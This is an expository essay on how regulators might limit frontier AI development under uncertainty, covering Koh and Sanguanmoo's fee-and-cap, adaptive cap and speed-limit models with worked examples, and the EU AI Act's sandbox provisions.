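In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI then called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

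In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that capabilities may soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories thought no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

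These requests are compatible with learning from deployment because they seek the ability to slow down when there is a reason to. The 2023 letter, by contrast, called for an immediate pause. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier, similar scheme in which developers would pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

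A conditional pause lets developers keep learning for as long as the results are good. But it protects people only if the warning comes before the harm. The tests OpenAI ran before giving its staff the long-running model gave no warning of the behaviour that later led the company to pause access.

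## How can a regulator limit a developer who pushes on in order to learn?

A developer that pauses when it sees a warning decides for itself how serious the warning is, and it may bear only part of the harm if it is wrong. Its interest in learning can then lead it to push the technology further than society would want.

Suppose the three-level technology can also hurt other people. If it is harmful, the developer still loses 3 at level 1 and 12 at level 2, but society, including the developer, loses 9 and 36. The gains of 2 and 10 are the same for both. The table gives the lowest belief at which leaving level 0 is worthwhile.

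| | If nobody will learn anything | If a pilot at level 1 reveals the state |
|---|---|---|
| For the developer | 0.545 | 0.231 |
| For society | 0.783 | 0.474 |

At a belief of 0.4, the pilot is worth 2.2 to the developer and −1.4 to society. The developer runs it because it gets the whole gain if the news is good but bears only a third of the harm if the news is bad.

At a belief of 0.4, only a tax of more than 2.2 on leaving level 0 would keep the developer there. A regulator that looked only at the developer's one-shot optimum would expect it to stay without any tax, because its expected payoff is −1 at level 1 and −3.2 at level 2. The right tax depends on how much the pilot will reveal, and the developer usually knows more about that than the regulator does. Setting a very high tax to be safe could block a pilot that would benefit society. At a belief of 0.5, for example, the pilot is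 worth 3.5 to the developer and 0.5 to society, so a tax above 3.5 would block it.

### A fee and a hard cap

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do if it does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. The regulator and the developer start with the same belief. Given any belief they might share, the level of development that the regulator would choose in a one-shot decision is no higher than the level the developer would choose, because the developer ignores some of the harm, gets more than its share of the gains, or is less averse to risk.

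The regulator announces in advance how much the developer must pay if it stops at each level. The payment cannot depend on whether the technology proves harmful, since this may become known only in the far future. Liability would bring the developer's interests closer to society's, but only up to the amount the developer can pay. If the harm to others at level l were 4l² and the developer could pay at most 100, liability would align their interests only up to level 5.

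The regulator judges each scheme by the lowest expected payoff it could get, across all the ways in which the developer might learn. By this measure, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, no scheme does better than a fixed fee for starting combined with a hard cap, a level that the developer may not pass. Let U be the developer's expected payoff, R the regulator's and μ₀ the starting belief. The cap L* is the level that maximises

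U(μ₀, l) + R(μ₀, l)

and the fee is U(μ₀, L*) − U(μ₀, 0).

The risk-averse developer with γ = 1 and a belief of 0.9 has a one-shot optimum of 1.10. A regulator with the same kind of payoffs but a risk aversion of ρ = 3 has a one-shot optimum of 0.37. The formulas give a cap of 0.44 and a fee of 0.27. The cap is slightly above the regulator's own optimum because the regulator also values the fee, and a higher cap lets it charge more. If revenue mattered little to the regulator, the cap would be close to 0.37.

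### Why there is no further tax below the cap, and no way past it

The fee equals the developer's expected gain from going to the cap without learning anything. A developer that expects to learn something is at least as willing to start as one that doesn't, because it can ignore what it learns, so the fee never keeps it out.

Once the developer has paid, going further costs it nothing extra until it reaches the cap. It stops earlier only if it has become so pessimistic that no higher level looks better. The regulator, which is more cautious at every belief, then also wants it to stop. With a tax on each further step, the developer might stop when the regulator wanted it to continue. For example, with a tax of 0.9 per unit of level, a developer with a belief of 0.9 that expected to learn nothing would never start. The regulator's payoff, before any revenue, would stay at −1 when it could have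 been −0.60 at level 0.37.

The developer and the regulator agree less at the cap. A developer at 0.44 wants to go further if its belief is above 0.71, but the regulator wants it to only if that belief is above 0.93. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a belief between these thresholds "weak optimism". The regulator cannot improve the guarantee by asking the developer how optimistic it is or by charging it to pass the cap. The developer would give whichever answer let it continue. To set a charge that only a strongly optimistic developer would pay, the regulator would have to guess how much a weakly optimistic one would pay for the chance to learn.

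The guarantee has a short proof. If the developer learns nothing, it goes to the cap, and the regulator gets R(μ₀, L*) plus the fee, which is −0.35 in the example. If the developer learns something, it either still goes to the cap or stops earlier, where the regulator is at least as well off as at the cap. The regulator's payoff at the cap is linear in the belief, and the developer's possible beliefs average to μ₀, so learning cannot bring the expected payoff below −0.35, but it may raise it. For example, if the developer learned the truth right after paying the fee, it would stop at level 0 with a harmful technology, and the regulator's expected payoff would be −0.07.

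No other scheme can guarantee the regulator more than −0.35, because the developer might learn nothing. The most the regulator could then get is the largest combined gain minus what the developer needs to take part. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fee and a cap remain the best choice if the regulator is also unsure of the developer's payoffs, or if the developer pays for its information and the regulator does not know the price.

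### When no news keeps the developer going

Without a cap, the worst case for the regulator is a developer that keeps getting slightly more confident that the technology is safe. Bad news proves that the technology is harmful, and the developer stops. As long as none comes, its confidence rises just enough to make the next step worth taking. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this a natural way to learn about technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash.

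In the exponential example, level l is the one-shot optimum when the odds that the technology is beneficial are exp(2γl). A developer with a belief of 0.9 learns nothing up to level 1.10, its one-shot optimum. From there on, bad news arrives just often enough to keep the odds at exp(2γl) as long as the developer has seen none. Since the technology is beneficial with probability 0.9, the probability that it is harmful and the developer has not found out is

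0.9 × exp(−2γl)

A myopic developer would stop at 1.10 and miss the news above it. A forward-looking developer is indifferent between stopping and continuing all the way up, and if bad news were slightly more frequent, it would strictly prefer to continue.

The chance of a mistaken continuation therefore shrinks at a rate of 2γ, twice the developer's risk aversion. But the regulator's loss from a harmful technology at level l is exp(ρl), which grows at a rate of ρ. Multiplying the two gives

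0.9 × exp((ρ − 2γ)l)

If ρ is greater than 2γ, the expected loss grows without limit as the highest possible level rises. If ρ equals 2γ, this term stays constant, but the total loss from developers that get bad news along the way still grows without limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's main text gives the condition once as 2ρ > γ and once as ρ > 2γ, and this calculation supports the second version. In the table, where γ = 1, a regulator with ρ = 1.5 meets the first condition but not the second, and its expected payoff never falls below −2.08.

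| Highest possible level | Chance that the developer gets there with a harmful technology | Regulator's expected payoff if ρ = 1.5 | If ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22% | −1.49 | −49 |
| 5 | 0.004% | −1.86 | −395 |
| 10 | 2 in a billion | −2.06 | −59,500 |

At level 5, the developer is right to be almost certain that the technology is beneficial. The regulator still loses heavily on average, because the rare mistakes happen at high levels. With the fee and the cap at 0.44, the regulator with ρ = 3 could count on at least −0.35, however high the technology could go.

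A constant tax per unit of level may not limit such a developer. Suppose a risk-neutral developer gains 1 per unit if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful, while the harm to others grows with the square of the level. With a tax of 0.4 per unit, the developer continues if it puts the probability that the technology is beneficial above 0.7. If evidence raised that probability to 0.71, the developer would go to the highest possible level, where the harm to others far outweighs everything else. A tax of 1 or more would stop all development. In the exponential example, however, a constant tax limits the developer because its gain from each further unit shrinks towards zero. With γ = 1 and a tax of 0.1 per unit, even a developer certain of success would stop at 2.30. A tax that rises steeply enough with the level also works, and a hard cap is an extreme case of this.

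Weitzman (1974) started the wider debate over whether regulators should set prices or quantities. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) likewise finds that a regulator who wants protection against its own uncertainty should limit the quantity. In that paper, the regulator is unsure about the costs and benefits of reducing something like pollution, not about what a developer will learn.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

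A fixed cap would hold back a good technology forever. Koh and Sanguanmoo regard the cap as a short-run rule, for when companies learn much faster than regulators. If the regulator also learns, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive cap, which rises or falls with the regulator's own belief.

The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop development if the developer knew only what the regulator knows. Suppose a public trial treats one patient before development begins, using the drug from the earlier examples. The drug cures three in four patients if it is good and one in four if it is bad. A cure would raise the cap from 0.44 to 0.67, and a failure would lower it to 0.22. If the regulator learned of the failure only after the developer had reached 0.44, it could stop the developer there but could not bring it back down to 0.22.

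The regulator does not change the cap in response to the developer's private results, however encouraging the developer says they are. A regulator with its own experts and access to test results can therefore safely allow more development than one without them. In the three-level example with a belief of 0.5, a regulator that will never see the pilot's result should set the cap at level 0, because society's expected loss is 3.5 at level 1 and 13 at level 2. A regulator that will see a conclusive result can allow the pilot, then raise the cap to level 2 only if the result is good. This plan is worth 0.5 to society.

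### Speed limits

The adaptive cap limits how far a technology may go, based on what the regulator has learned. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo also limit how soon it may get there, in a setting where information comes both from raising the technology's level and from the passage of time. Under their adaptive speed limit, the regulator charges no fee but sets a maximum level for each date, based on what it has learned by then. This limits how much the level can rise from one date to the next.

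At each date, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Suppose the three-level technology is believed to be beneficial with probability 0.95, everyone will learn next period whether it is, and a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today. Jumping to level 2 at once is worth 8.9 to the developer and 7.7 to society, while waiting is worth 8.55 to both. The developer therefore prefers to jump, but the regulator should hold the level at 0 for one period, then allow level 2 if the technology is beneficial. A permanent cap could not do this, because a cap at level 0 would lose the gain and a cap at level 2 would allow the jump.

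This rule gives the best guarantee for a similar reason to the fixed cap. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than it would by controlling the technology directly. If the developer knows more, it may choose to go more slowly than the limit allows. In the example, the developer and society lose the same gain from going slowly if the technology is good, but society avoids three times as much harm as the developer does if it is bad. So whenever the developer prefers to go slowly, society gains at least as much from the delay as the developer does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for any developer whose payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's, which covers developers that ignore some harms or take more than their share of the gains.

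Several other schemes offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator might later want to abandon them. For instance, a scheme could pay the developer a bonus for going all the way up to the limit. Once development was under way, the regulator would want to withdraw the bonus, because the developer would then stop early more often, which benefits society. A policy is time-consistent if there is never a point at which a replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only scheme that is both time-consistent and robust to what the developer knows and wants.

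A developer that expects the rules to change may try to influence the change, for example by stopping until the regulator offers better terms. Under a speed limit, it has no reason to expect better terms as long as the regulator's aims stay the same. The theorem does not cover a new government with different aims or a regulator that gives in to lobbying.

### What the results take for granted

All these schemes assume that the regulator can measure the technology's level and stop the developer from passing a given point. The computing power used in training is fairly easy to measure, but as training methods improve, a developer can build a more capable model with the same amount. A cap on computing power would therefore have to fall over time to keep the danger at the same level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them, and they acknowledge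 that AI may still be some way from needing any.

A regulator that plans for the worst case also gives up gains in better ones. Suppose society's belief in the three-level technology is 0.7, the regulator will not see the pilot's result, and the pilot either reveals the state to the developer or shows nothing. With a cap at level 0, society gets 0. Without a cap, society's expected gain from a conclusive pilot is 4.3, because the developer stops if the technology is harmful. If the pilot shows nothing, the developer goes on to level 2, and society's expected loss is 3.8.

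A regulator that wants the highest guaranteed payoff sets the cap. If it instead maximises its expected payoff, it sets no cap when it thinks the pilot has more than a 47% chance of being conclusive. A regulator could also minimise its largest possible regret, the gap between the payoff it gets and the payoff it could have had if it had known how informative the pilot would be. This regulator would also set no cap, because its largest regret is 4.3 with the cap and 3.8 without it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to choose a fixed rule for AI laboratories before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The choice matters less if the regulator can see the pilot's result. It can then set the cap at level 1 and raise it after good news, which gives society 4.3 if the pilot is conclusive and −1.3 if it shows nothing.

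Koh and Sanguanmoo also model a developer with no rivals. Their case for leaving development below the cap untaxed depends on the developer stopping when it gets bad news. A developer in a race may continue anyway, because a rival would take its place if it stopped. A cap that covered every competitor would still limit how far they went, but it might no longer give the best guarantee. If it covered only some of them, the others could exceed it.

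The theory also assumes that the developer always wants to push the technology at least as far as society does. If rivals can copy what the developer learns, it may stop too soon, and a cap cannot correct that.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their fee and cap to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under supervision without immediately facing all the usual rules. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted them by the early 2020s.

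A regulatory sandbox partly resembles the cap in the theory. It lets companies experiment within limits, and it lets the regulator learn before deciding what to allow next. But companies usually choose whether to enter a sandbox, whereas the cap applies to every developer. A company that leaves a sandbox can also sell to the whole market if it meets the ordinary rules, so the sandbox limits an early stage of a product and not how far the product can eventually go.

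Most of the evidence that sandboxes work concerns aims other than preventing harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that found a 15% increase in funding for companies in the British sandbox. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it does not show whether the sandbox prevented any harm.

### Article 57 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that July to postpone it. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The regulation also allows the EU's AI Office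 to run a sandbox for the whole Union.

Article 57 of the AI Act, given in its amended form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a company develop and test a system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The company and the authority first agree on a plan that sets out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable of the tests. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can reduce effectively, the authority can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently.

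The company remains liable for damage to others, but authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This is like having no tax below the cap, since the company pays the state no penalty for experimenting within the agreed limits. But small companies normally enter for free, while the fee in Koh and Sanguanmoo's first model takes the developer's entire expected gain.

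Article 57 also provides for some of the learning that an adaptive cap needs. The authority writes an exit report on each company's test results and publishes a yearly account of incidents and lessons, which can lead to changes in the rules. But companies can also use the exit report to speed up approval, and one stated aim of the sandboxes is faster access to the market. An authority under pressure to show that its sandbox helps business may be slow to act on a doubtful result.

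Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 limits these tests to six months, which can be extended once by another six. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This requirement avoids much of the problem of irreversibility. But if the authority doesn't reply to an application within 30 days, the test generally counts as approved, so an overworked regulator may let through a test it hasn't examined.

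None of these rules caps the level of the technology. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. The sandbox's limits therefore do not bind a company that trains a larger model in its laboratory to find out what the model can do.
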